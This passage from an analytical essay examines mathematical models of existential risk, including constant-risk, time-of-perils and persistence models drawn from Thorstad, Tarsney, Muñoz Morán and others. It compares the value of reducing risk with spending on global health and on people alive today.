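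Exponential growth is a more serious problem for Thorstad's argument. If value grows by a fixed percentage each century, the expected value of the future becomes infinite once growth is fast enough to offset the risk. At a risk of 20% a century, growth of 25% a century (about 0.22% a year) is enough. Economies often grow much faster than that. Thorstad replies that such growth can't last. If income per person grew at 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. He also doubts that well-being rises in proportion to wealth. Sittler thinks physics rules out permanent exponential growth, and that cubic growth is the best humanity can hope for in the long run.

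Growth that lasts for a limited time is more plausible, and its effect is modest. Sittler considers a risk of 10% per century and a population that grows by 11% per century for 15 centuries, ending up 4.9 times as large. Halving this century's risk would then be worth about 0.8 centuries at today's population, compared with about 0.4 centuries over the same period without growth. Sittler's own figure is more than eight centuries, because he left out a factor of 10% when he put the numbers into his formula.

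Thorstad also doubts that cubic growth is likely. Demographers expect the world's population to shrink, and a civilisation would have to be unusually intent on expansion to spread in every direction and keep going for many centuries. Expansion would also need to begin soon, because if risk is high, humanity probably wouldn't survive to see a later start. Even if he is wrong, the safer world still has the advantage in the cubic column. Cubic growth would, however, weaken his other conclusion, that high risk makes it hard to find astronomical value in lowering risk, since removing a tenth of a 20% risk would be worth 60 centuries like this one.

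### Later events that cancel an action's effect

Extinction is not the only event that can end the benefit of an action. If people prevent human extinction, but another intelligent species would otherwise have evolved and built a civilisation a few million years later, the benefit lasts only until that species would have appeared. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney models both possibilities and asks how often such events can happen before it becomes better to spend money on people alive now.

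Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. The alternative is to spend the money on reducing existential risk, which raises the probability that a civilisation exists 1,000 years from now by a small amount, *p*. Any benefit in the first 1,000 years is left out. After that, cancelling events happen at an average rate of λ per year (Tarsney writes *r*, but this is a different quantity from the risk level used so far). The expected value of reducing existential risk is

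*p* × ∫ [*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ × *n*(*t*)] × e^(−λ*t*) d*t*

*v*ₑ is the value produced on Earth each year, *v*ₛ is the value produced around each settled star each year, and *n*(*t*) is the number of stars settled by time *t*. The last term, e^(−λ*t*), is the probability that nothing has cancelled the effect by time *t*. The integral runs from 1,000 years from now until the universe can no longer support life.

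If humanity never leaves the Solar System, the formula comes to roughly *p* × *v*ₑ/λ, where *p* is the absolute reduction in risk, *v*ₑ is the value of a year, and λ is the annual rate at which the benefit ends. This matches the constant-risk model, except that it uses years instead of centuries. If humanity settles the stars, the value of each year grows with the cube of time, and a tenfold fall in λ makes the action about 10,000 times as valuable over much of the range.

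Tarsney chose numbers that are unfavorable to the case for reducing existential risk. He supposes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for 1,000 years, could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys a proportional share of that effort, so *p* is about two in a hundred trillion. He also assumes that Earth produces six billion QALYs a year, about what he estimates it produces today, and that each settled star supports 300 million people. With these numbers, reducing existential risk beats public health only if cancelling events are rarer than the following rates.

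| Assumptions | Highest rate per year | Equivalent chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity settles the stars | 0.000135 | 1.3% |
| Humanity stays in the Solar System | 0.000000012 | about 1 in 830,000 |
| Humanity stays in the Solar System, with kinder assumptions | 0.006 | 45% |

In the third row, $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and the Solar System produces 100 times as much value as Earth does now. These changes raise the threshold by a factor of 500,000. A risk of one in six per century, continued indefinitely, is about 0.0018 per year. That is more than 13 times the threshold in the first row and about 150,000 times the threshold in the second, but well below the threshold in the third.

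Tarsney's results support the claim that continuing danger lowers the value of survival, but they don't show that a permanently dangerous world isn't worth protecting. Whether it is worth protecting depends at least as much on how much a million dollars lowers the risk. The thresholds also assume that we know the rate, and even a small chance that it is much lower can greatly raise the expected value.

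The rates in the table apply only from 1,000 years ahead, so a high estimate of existential risk for this century doesn't imply a high λ unless there is reason to think the danger will continue for that long. Tarsney does take that possibility seriously. People a hundred years ago could not have imagined most of the risks that worry us now, so later discoveries may bring new ones.

The model also applies to actions unrelated to survival. If someone reforms a political institution, a later government might reverse the reform, or others might have made the same change a few decades later anyway. Tarsney suspects that events like these are more frequent than events that cancel the effect of preventing extinction. If so, the effects of reforms are expected to end sooner, though reforms might still be better investments if they are much easier to achieve.

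### Catastrophes that leave people alive

The constant-risk model leaves out permanent collapse and permanent dystopia. Adding dystopia in the simplest way does not change the model's result, even though a future of great suffering would be much worse than an empty one.

Let *U* be the value of everything that happens after a catastrophe, which may be positive, zero or negative. Then

*V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*) + *rU*, which gives *V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* + *U*

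Surviving this century is worth *v* + *V*, and failing to survive it is worth *U*. The difference is *v*/*r*, as before. If the risk never falls, the catastrophe will eventually happen, so preventing it this century only postpones it. The benefit is the additional good centuries people get before then.

This assumes that the dystopia is equally bad whenever it begins. If it would end at a fixed date, perhaps when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, delaying it also shortens it. If each century of dystopia has a value of −*u*, each century of delay replaces a loss of *u* with a gain of *v*, so reducing the risk by a fraction *f* is worth about *f*(*v* + *u*). This is twice as much as before if the dystopia is as bad as the present is good, and could be astronomically more if a vast population lives in misery. If survivors of a collapse would still have lives worth living, the reduction is worth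 less than *fv*.

Thorstad expects that counting other catastrophes would not make reducing existential risk more important. He is right that it doesn't make reducing a permanently high risk more valuable than reducing a permanently low one, since *r* cancels out here too. But counting them can make reducing the risk much more valuable, whatever its level, if the catastrophe is bad enough and delay shortens it.

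The model also leaves out changes that affect the future without changing the chance of survival. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives the examples of locked-in values, institutions and distributions of power. A high risk of extinction would also reduce the value of many such changes, because fewer people would live to benefit from them.

### The value of protecting people alive today

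A limit of *v* is low only in comparison with the astronomical numbers that longtermists often use. If a year is worth six billion QALYs, as Tarsney assumes, a century is worth 600 billion. Thorstad notes that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good than removing a trillionth of this century's risk. Removing that much risk would be worth 0.6 QALYs, which public health programmes could provide for about $60 at the rate Tarsney assumes. But removing a millionth of the risk would be worth 600,000 QALYs, which would cost the same programmes about $60 million to provide.

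Even if the risk were 20% in every century, reducing it could be an excellent use of money. Surviving this century would be worth 5*v*, or three trillion QALYs, so to match 10,000 QALYs from public health, $1 million would have to lower the risk by about one in 300 million. Tarsney's deliberately low estimate of the reduction is more than 160,000 times too small. But he also cites a 2017 estimate by Todd that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, or one in ten million for each $1 million. At that rate, reducing the risk would do 30 times as much good as public health. Assuming a constant risk of 2% instead of 20% would make survival only ten times as valuable, so the disagreement about how far spending can reduce the risk matters far more here.

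Most of this value still belongs to people who haven't been born, but Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley show that the economic case for lowering the risk doesn't depend on counting them. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. They consider any catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, whether or not it causes extinction. Using Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, they put the risk at about 17% over the next hundred years. If that risk is spread evenly, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

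Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they expect it to lower the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, this would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of saving a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. They then assume the government pays all the costs at the start and the benefits arrive only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefits are still worth $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

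The weakest part of the calculation is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that fit the present evidence and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They don't use the record of similar programmes to estimate how much the measures would reduce the risk. On their other assumptions, the package would still pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.062 points, or by 0.077 points if only Americans alive today count. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a more typical value for a life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

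They prefer this argument to the usual longtermist one because, if the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would not accept that. The constant-risk model also avoids this conclusion, since at 20% risk per century the loss from extinction is only five centuries like this one. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today, and says his argument does little to challenge them.

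For people alive today, cutting a risk by a given fraction does become more valuable as the risk rises. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk saves ten times as many of them, in expectation, as removing a tenth of a 2% risk. Continuing danger reduces that benefit only slightly, because they are exposed to it only for the rest of their lives. At 20% per century, someone with 40 years left to live has about a 9% chance of dying in a later catastrophe.

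## How long a reduction in risk lasts

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that an action lowers the risk for one century and then stops working. The effects of real actions could be much shorter or much longer. Muñoz Morán gives the examples of a law restricting computing power for AI, which politicians might overturn after five years, and a shield in space that protects the Earth from asteroids for thousands of years. How long an action keeps lowering the risk is different from how long the people it saves survive afterward.

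Brief protection can lead to long survival, although Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, doubts that it often does. Grilo expects that preventing extinction in the next few decades would mostly shift probability from humanity dying out very soon to futures that are only slightly better, such as ones where it dies out a little later. The effects of programmes that can be measured accurately, such as those in global health, seem to fade after years or decades. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments with the example of medical care during birth, which can benefit a child for life. Birth takes up about 0.0001% of a life, but care during it can add far more than that to a person's life expectancy.

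Cotton-Barratt is right that the two durations can be very different. The size of the difference depends on later risk, since a baby saved in the middle of a deadly epidemic can expect fewer extra years than one saved in safer times. Grilo also argues that we should start out sceptical that humanity is passing through an especially dangerous infancy, and Cotton-Barratt accepts this as a fair point.

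### Protection for many centuries

*High risk, low reward* extends the constant-risk model to actions that last longer than a century. Suppose people remove all the risk for the next *N* centuries, and it then returns to its old level. Humanity is certain to survive those *N* centuries, and its prospects afterwards will be the same as they are now. The value of the future rises from *V* to *Nv* + *V*, so the action is worth *Nv* at any level of risk.

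A smaller reduction could also last forever. If people cut the risk by a fraction *f* in every century, it falls from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r* for good. Putting the lower risk into the formula for the value of the future and subtracting the old value gives

value of a permanent reduction = *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*

If the risk is 20%, a permanent 10% cut lowers it to 18% and raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 4.56*v*, a gain of 0.56*v*. A permanent 90% cut lowers the risk to 2% and adds 45*v*. The table shows the value of a 10% cut that lasts for different lengths of time.

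| Risk in every century | Cut lasts one century | Cut lasts five centuries | Cut lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1*v* | 0.35*v* | 0.56*v* |
| 2% | 0.1*v* | 0.48*v* | 5.6*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.1*v* | 0.50*v* | 56*v* |

The level of risk does not affect the value of a reduction that lasts one century, but a permanent reduction is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%. Protection in a later century helps only if somebody is alive to benefit. So if the danger continues, a high level of risk lowers the value of an action more the longer its protection lasts.

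Thorstad grants that an institution founded today might lower the risk for several centuries, but doubts that it would survive, or leave successors, for millions of years. This doubt matters little at 20% risk, where a small reduction lasting ten centuries is worth 89% as much as a permanent one. It matters much more at 0.2% risk, where the same ten centuries are worth only 2% as much.

### A model in years

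Muñoz Morán's model uses years instead of centuries, so it can represent an action that reduces risk for only a few years. The user supplies a risk and a value for every future year. The expected value of the future is the sum of those values, each multiplied by the chance that humanity survives to the end of that year. An action with persistence *P* reduces the risk by a fraction *f* in only the first *P* years. If the risks in the first four years are 50%, 50%, 20% and 40%, halving them for three years gives 25%, 25%, 10% and 40%.

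In the main worked example, the risk of extinction is 0.2229% a year for a century and 0.01% a year after that. Every year is worth the same, and the world ends after 10,000 years. The risk over the first century adds up to 20%. (Muñoz Morán's text once calls this a one-in-five chance of surviving, but the calculation uses a one-in-five chance of extinction.) Without any action to reduce the risk, humanity can expect about 5,116.5 more years.

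Suppose an action halves the risk for the first five years. The chance of surviving those years rises by about 0.554 percentage points, from 98.9% to 99.4%. If humanity survives them, it can expect about 5,170 more years, and 0.554% of 5,170 is 28.6. So although the action reduces risk for only five years, it is worth 28.6 years of a world like today's.

Most of that value comes from the low risk after the first century. If the risk stayed at 0.2229% a year forever, people who survived the five years could expect only about 448 more years, and the same action would be worth about 2.5 years. The 10,000-year limit matters too, because without it the action would be worth about 45 years. Persistence is five years in all three cases.

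Most projects could not come close to halving the risk of extinction, so Muñoz Morán also considers a cut of 0.01% of the risk. The table shows the value of that cut if the annual risk stays at 0.2229% and every year is worth the same.

| How long the cut lasts | Value in years of today's world | The same value in shorter units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0001 | 53 minutes |
| 5 years | 0.000498 | 4.4 hours |
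| 50 years | 0.00474 | 42 hours |
| 500 years | 0.0302 | 11 days |
| 2,000 years | 0.0443 | 16 days |

Muñoz Morán counts a year of the world's existence as eight billion people enjoying 0.85 QALYs each. Even the cut in risk that lasts one year, which adds about an hour to the world's expected existence, is therefore worth about 680,000 QALYs.

Going from five years to 50 makes the cut 9.5 times as valuable, but going from 500 to 2,000 adds less than half again. Each further year of protection is worth *f* years of today's world, multiplied by the chance that humanity is still there to receive it. For a small cut, these add up to

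value in years ≈ *f* × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*P*)/*r*

where *r* is now the annual risk. As *P* grows, the value approaches *f*/*r*, which here is 0.045 years. No amount of persistence can take it above that.

These diminishing returns set in slowly. At this level of risk, the value of an extra year of protection takes about 310 years to fall by half. An extra year is therefore only about 25% more valuable for an action that lasts one year than for one that lasts a hundred, though Muñoz Morán writes that it is much more valuable. A project that lasts 40 years is nearly twice as good as one that lasts 20.

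*How bad would human extinction be?*, Rethink Priorities' summary of its own research, concludes that a reduction in risk must be fairly persistent to have great value, and that such persistence "could be implausible". Muñoz Morán's results from that research don't support the first claim. In the scenario where the danger ends and value grows with the cube of time, a 0.01% cut in risk that lasts a single year is worth about 10,900 years of today's world. If the danger continues and value doesn't grow, the same cut can last 2,000 years and still be worth only 16 days. With persistence fixed at five years, the results across all 20 scenarios differ by a factor of about 110 million, so assumptions about the world after the action matter far more than how long the reduction lasts.

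### Repeal, and what others would have done anyway

Muñoz Morán conjectures that a reduction in risk is unlikely to last more than 50 years. Political and technological changes weaken the effects of an action over time, and somebody else would probably have done something similar eventually. Muñoz Morán adds that an action might lower the risk a lot for a short time or a little for a long time, but that few actions lower it a lot for a long time. That is plausible, but it doesn't support a limit of 50 years, because it allows small reductions, such as the 0.01% cut in the table, to last for centuries.

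The possibility that others would have acted raises a problem that Muñoz Morán leaves open. Suppose an action protects humanity for ten years, but without it someone else would have taken the same step in year five. MacAskill and colleagues offer a way of working out how much credit the action deserves. Let *T* be how long the protection lasts if the action happens, Δ*T* the part of that time that the action adds, and Δ*V* the value it adds. Then

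- significance = Δ*V*/Δ*T*
- persistence = *T*
- contingency = Δ*T*/*T*

and multiplying the three together gives Δ*V*. Persistence here includes time when the protection would have been in place anyway. Multiplying it by contingency leaves only the extra time, which is what a model of risk reduction needs.

Suppose new technology will make the step useless at the end of year ten, whoever takes it. With the action, protection lasts ten years. Without it, protection would begin at the start of year five and last six years. The action adds four of the ten years, so its contingency is 0.4.

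The answer changes if the step works for ten years from whenever somebody takes it, and nobody repeats it. Acting now protects years one to ten, while leaving it to the other person protects years five to fourteen. Acting now adds no protected time, so its contingency is zero and calculating its significance would mean dividing by zero. MacAskill and colleagues give an alternative definition that avoids this, in which contingency is the share of the total value that the action adds. At a constant risk of 0.2229% a year, that share is about 0.9%, because people are slightly more likely to be alive for the earlier protection. The action is worth about as much as one extra month of protection, compared with four extra years in the previous case. Acting now would be worth much more if most of the danger fell in the first four years.

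In *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, writing as zdgroff (2023), tracked more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. Each result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, so the policies that barely passed should resemble those that barely failed. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the policies that passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that failed.

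This comparison covers both of Muñoz Morán's reasons for doubt. The share of successful policies in force falls from 100% to just under 80% because some are repealed, and the share of failed ones in force rises from zero to just under 40% because other people pass them later. About half of the successful policies still in force after a century would have been in force anyway. But the gap between the two groups stays at about 40 percentage points or more, so winning the vote adds roughly 40 years or more to a policy's expected time in force during the first century alone. Because the gap hardly narrows after the first few decades, zdgroff thinks the full figure is probably at least 100 years, whereas charity evaluators had typically assumed about five.

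The best explanation zdgroff found for why policies persist is that people stop thinking about them once the referendum is over. Policies that attracted more public interest were less persistent, and failed bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. These exceptions matter for existential risk because a law about a frightening technology may stay in the news for decades, and politicians can usually make it a little stricter or looser.

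A law can also remain in force after it has stopped lowering the risk. Rules on handling a dangerous virus do little once people can make the virus by a method the rules don't mention. The referendums give good reason to doubt a general limit of 50 years, but they show only how long laws last, which may be longer than the protection they provide. Cotton-Barratt suggests that saving a species from extinction may be a clearer case of a lasting effect, since conservation has grown over time and a species saved early may now survive indefinitely. Grilo replies that this wouldn't show a lasting gain in well-being, but for human extinction the relevant effect is survival.

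### Estimates that assume a safe billion years

Some famous estimates of the value of lowering existential risk assume a reduction that seems tiny but applies to the whole future. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, takes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a billion people inhabit the Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom infers that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

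Thorstad objects that this works only for cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point in the billion years. If the risk per century is a constant *r*, the cumulative risk over *N* centuries is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*, and a billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, *r* must be no more than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). If the risk this century is 20%, people today would need to lower it about 100,000-fold, and later generations would have to keep it there.

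A lasting reduction in risk depends on the cooperation of later generations, who had no say in the original decision. Present generations have little power to make them cooperate. If one generation runs a one-in-ten risk of extinction, the next 100,000 would have to run no risk at all to bring the average risk per generation down to one in a million. Each generation would suffer only a tiny fraction of the harm from extinction, and none could punish a later one for being careless.

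Thorstad's objection is correct if the danger continues, but Bostrom's estimate doesn't need a lasting reduction if later centuries will be safe anyway. Suppose the risk after this century is one in a billion per century. Humanity then has a 99% chance of surviving the remaining centuries, so lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point lowers the cumulative risk by almost as much. Thorstad mostly sets aside the possibility that the risk will soon fall.

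### Ignoring the other dangers

Thorstad also criticises estimates that treat one danger as if it were the only one. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of itself. They assumed that a catastrophe would destroy 10¹⁶ years of life, which is ten billion people for a million years. The cost of saving a year of life is then

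$250 billion / (catastrophes expected per century × 10¹⁶ × 1%)

This leaves out the chance that something else kills everyone first. Thorstad writes the total risk as *r* = *b* + *n*, where *b* is the biological risk and *n* is the risk from everything else. If the spending lowers *b* by 1% in this century only, it adds 10¹² × 0.01*b*/*r* years of life. If it lowers *b* by 1% in every century, the gain is larger by a factor of about 1/*r*. The table gives the cost of saving a year of life, using three ranges for the number of biological catastrophes expected per century.

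| Biological catastrophes per century | No other danger | 20% total risk, cut in every century | 20% total risk, cut in one century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad compares these figures with about $100 for the best global health charities. Most of the original estimates beat that, but none of those in the last column do.

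Millett and Snyder-Beattie's formula seems to value a 1% reduction in risk for a single century, not for every century as Thorstad says. It multiplies the number of catastrophes expected in that century by the life each would destroy, assuming that humanity would otherwise be safe for a million years. Their figures should therefore be compared with the last column, where the cost is 2,000 times as high. The whole difference comes from later risk, because survivors who face a 20% risk every century can expect the equivalent of about 500 more years instead of a million. Making the reduction permanent would lower the cost only by a factor of five.

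The last-column figures in the lower two rows would be a twentieth as large if the total risk were 1% instead of 20%, because people saved from a pandemic would be less likely to die of something else soon afterwards.

Thorstad's remaining criticism is about how many people there will be. Estimates such as Bostrom's assume that people will fill the Earth or the galaxy, but fertility is falling almost everywhere. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that no more than about 30 billion people are still to be born, even if nothing ever threatens humanity's survival. Thorstad also changes Tarsney's model of space settlement so that settlers spend about a thousand years developing each planet before moving on. Lowering existential risk then beats public health only if the risk is below about 0.15% per century, compared with 1.3% in Tarsney's version. Both changes reduce the value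 of survival without affecting how long a reduction in risk lasts.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that none of this lowers the value of preventing extinction by enough to matter. If there were only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk, and then a 10% chance that it would get there before something else destroyed it, the value of preventing extinction now would fall by a factor of 100. That reduction would make little practical difference if the future could contain 10⁵² people.

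The reply depends on how likely a long future is, but not on how long the reduction in risk lasts, because an action that lowered risk for only one dangerous year could still save a future of billions of years. One commenter, mhendric, pointed out that the case for lowering risk began with the claim that dangerous technology threatens an enormous future, and now also needs some technology that will bring all the other risks down to almost nothing. Another, Arepo, objected that larger promised rewards are usually less likely in ordinary life, and saw no reason why astronomically large ones should be an exception. But Arepo also thought that a civilisation spread across several star systems would be almost impossible to destroy, which is one way the risk could fall without anyone today having to keep it low.

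## When a dangerous period is followed by safety

A dangerous period can be highly influential if safety follows it, because survivors can then expect a future far longer than the few centuries they could expect in a permanently dangerous world. How much the later safety raises the period's influence depends mainly on how many dangerous centuries are still ahead. The models in this section assume that the risk will fall, and whether it will is a separate question.

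### The time of perils model

In *High risk, low reward*, the time of perils lasts *N* centuries, counting the present one, with a risk of *r* in each. If humanity survives them all, the risk drops permanently to a much lower level. The safe era then follows the constant-risk model with that lower risk. If the lower risk is 0.1% per century, the safe era's value, *V_safe*, is 999*v*.

Humanity reaches the safe era with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*. Suppose *r* is 20%. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, this probability is 64% and the whole future is worth about 641*v*. If it lasts ten centuries, the probability is 11% and the future is worth about 111*v*. If it lasts fifty, the probability is about one in 70,000 and the future is worth about 4*v*, the same as if the danger never ended.

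Suppose people now remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. To reach safety, the people this saves must still get through the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries, which they do with probability (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1). So the chance of reaching safety rises by *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1). The people saved also enjoy some dangerous centuries on the way, and adding these gives

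value of the cut = *fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *V_safe*

The term before the plus sign is the value gained during the dangerous period. It cannot exceed *fv*, which is what the cut would be worth if the danger were permanent, so nearly all the value of a worthwhile cut comes from the term with *V_safe*, which Thorstad calls the "crucial factor". The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when *r* is 20%.

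| Dangerous centuries | Chance of reaching safety | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 | 33% | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 | 11% | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 27*v* |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 3*v* |
| 50 | 0.001% | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries as the value for a two-century period with a later risk of 0.1%. His formula and table give 16.)

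Thorstad concludes that lowering existential risk has astronomical value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The length matters because each extra century at 20% risk multiplies the chance of reaching safety by 0.8, halving it about every three centuries. If later risk is ten times lower, reducing current risk becomes about ten times as valuable when safety is two centuries away, but its value barely changes when safety is fifty centuries away.

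Thorstad illustrates this with someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but who will probably live a long and happy life if they survive until Monday. It makes sense for this person to spend a lot on staying alive. If the daily 20% risk continued for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and he thinks they should try to enjoy the time they have left. Removing a tenth of Saturday's risk raises the chance of surviving the weekend from 64% to 65.6%. Someone facing the dangerous year can expect about four more full days of life and has around a 4 in 10³⁶ chance of surviving the year, so removing a tenth of one day's risk has no noticeable effect on their long-term prospects.

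Thorstad goes too far when he writes that once the dangerous period approaches 50 centuries, or later risk approaches even 1%, it is very hard to see how changing the model could make the cut highly valuable. His own formula for quadratic growth can do it. If value grows quadratically from the start of the safe era and later risk is 1%, *V_safe* is about two million *v*, and the cut is worth about 31,500*v* when the danger lasts two centuries. If later risk is 0.1%, the cut is worth about 700*v* even when the danger lasts 50 centuries. Such growth may never happen, but anyone who expects it can still value the cut highly with a longer dangerous period or a higher later risk than the table suggests.

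The cut is also worth more if it lasts. With a later risk of 0.1%, removing a tenth of the risk in every dangerous century is worth 32*v* if there are two such centuries, 43*v* if there are five, 30*v* if there are ten and 0.6*v* if there are fifty. The value rises at first because the cut reduces risk in more centuries, then falls because the chance of reaching safety shrinks.

All these figures depend on a sudden drop in risk. Muñoz Morán also tries a risk that declines gradually. If every year is worth the same, a 0.01% cut in risk that lasts one year is worth about 53 minutes of today's world when the danger is permanent, 55 minutes when it declines gradually, and 15.5 hours when it ends suddenly. A faster or deeper decline would raise the 55-minute figure, but believing that risk is slowly falling is not enough to support estimates based on the time of perils.

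### Where more danger stops adding value

For a given length of dangerous period, a higher risk has two effects on the crucial factor. It increases *r*, the amount of risk that a fractional cut works on, and it reduces (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1), the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries. To find where the two effects balance, take the slope of *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) with respect to *r*:

slope = (1 − *r*)^(*N*−2) × (1 − *Nr*)

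If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, the value of cutting the risk by a given fraction rises with the risk per century, *r*, until *r* reaches 1/*N*, and then falls. The value therefore peaks at a risk of 50% per century if the period lasts two centuries, 10% if it lasts ten, and 2% if it lasts fifty. If only the present century is dangerous, the value keeps rising in proportion to the risk.

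The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when later risk is 0.1%.

| Risk in each dangerous century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2*v* | 2.0*v* | 1.7*v* | 0.8*v* |
| 10% | 10*v* | 9.0*v* | 3.9*v* | 0.16*v* |
| 20% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 50% | 50*v* | 25*v* | 0.2*v* | 0.1*v* |

Whether pessimism or optimism about risk gives the stronger case for action therefore depends on how long one expects the danger to last. If safety is two centuries away, the cut in risk is about 13 times as valuable when the risk per century is 50% as when it is 2%. If safety is ten centuries away, the cut is less than an eighth as valuable at the higher risk.

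At the level of risk where a fractional cut is most valuable, humanity's chance of surviving the whole dangerous period is 25% if the period lasts two centuries, 35% if it lasts ten, and never more than about 37%. As a rough test for periods of more than one century, extra danger makes a fractional cut more valuable if humanity will probably survive the period, and less valuable if its chance of surviving is much less than one in four.

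Ord puts existential risk at one in six this century and expects the dangerous period to last a few centuries. At that level of risk, a slight increase makes it more valuable to cut this century's risk by a given fraction if the period lasts fewer than six centuries, as Ord expects. If it lasted three centuries, doubling the risk in each to one in three would make the same fractional cut only about 28% more valuable, and halving the risk would make the cut about 40% less valuable. Someone who accepts Ord's whole view can therefore reasonably treat the high risk as a reason to act.

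Thorstad's discussion obscures this. He notes that the value of the future falls as the dangerous period gets longer and as the risk within it rises, and then writes that the same trends reappear in the value of reducing risk. The crucial factor does fall as the period gets longer, but it falls with rising risk only when the risk is above 1/*N*. In his example of two centuries at 20% risk each, doubling the risk raises the value of the cut from 16*v* to 24*v*.

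The peak assumes that effort cuts this century's risk by a fixed fraction. Cutting it by one percentage point instead is worth 0.01 × (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *V_safe*, ignoring the small value of the dangerous centuries themselves. This value falls as *r* rises if the danger lasts more than one century, and doesn't depend on *r* if it lasts only one. In the log-odds model of effort described earlier, a small unit of effort is worth *k* × *r*(1 − *r*)^*N* × *V_safe*, and the peak moves down to 1/(*N* + 1), which is about 9% instead of 10% for a ten-century danger.

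The peak stays at almost the same level of risk when the value of later centuries grows, because a larger *V_safe* multiplies the crucial factor by the same amount at every level of risk. The peak is also at nearly the same level for a small cut in risk that lasts through the whole period.

### Comparing centuries within one history

The peak at 1/*N* is relevant to someone who is unsure how dangerous the whole period is and wants to know what would follow if the risk were higher in every dangerous century. A donor choosing between spending now and leaving money to a later century has to compare centuries within the same history, and danger affects that comparison differently. The calculation and numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a published model.

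Take a history with several dangerous centuries, each with its own risk, followed by safety. Call humanity's chance of surviving all of them *P*. Removing a fraction *f* of the risk in one century raises the chance of surviving that century from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r* + *fr*. The other centuries stay the same, so *P* rises in the same proportion:

gain = *f* × *r*/(1 − *r*) × *P* × *V_safe*

Here *P* and *V_safe* are the same whichever century people act in, so the value of cutting a century's risk by a given fraction is proportional to *r*/(1 − *r*), the odds of catastrophe in that century. This value keeps rising as the risk rises, with no peak. The odds are 1 in a century with a 50% risk and 1/9 in one with a 10% risk, so removing a tenth of the risk is worth nine times as much in the more dangerous century.

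When one century is more dangerous than another in the same history, what comes after both is the same, because humanity has to survive both to get there. By contrast, someone who learns that every dangerous century is riskier than they thought also learns that humanity is less likely to reach safety.

Reducing risk does somewhat more good in a more dangerous century even if people can lower the risk by only a fixed number of percentage points. Taking one point off a century's risk raises *P* by 0.01 × *P*/(1 − *r*), which is only modestly larger in a riskier century: 50% larger at a risk of 40% than at 10%. If effort instead lowers the log-odds of the risk by a fixed amount, the gain is proportional to *r*. On all three measures, then, someone who knows only that one century of a given history is more dangerous than another, and expects equal work to achieve equal results in both, should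 expect to do more good in the more dangerous one.

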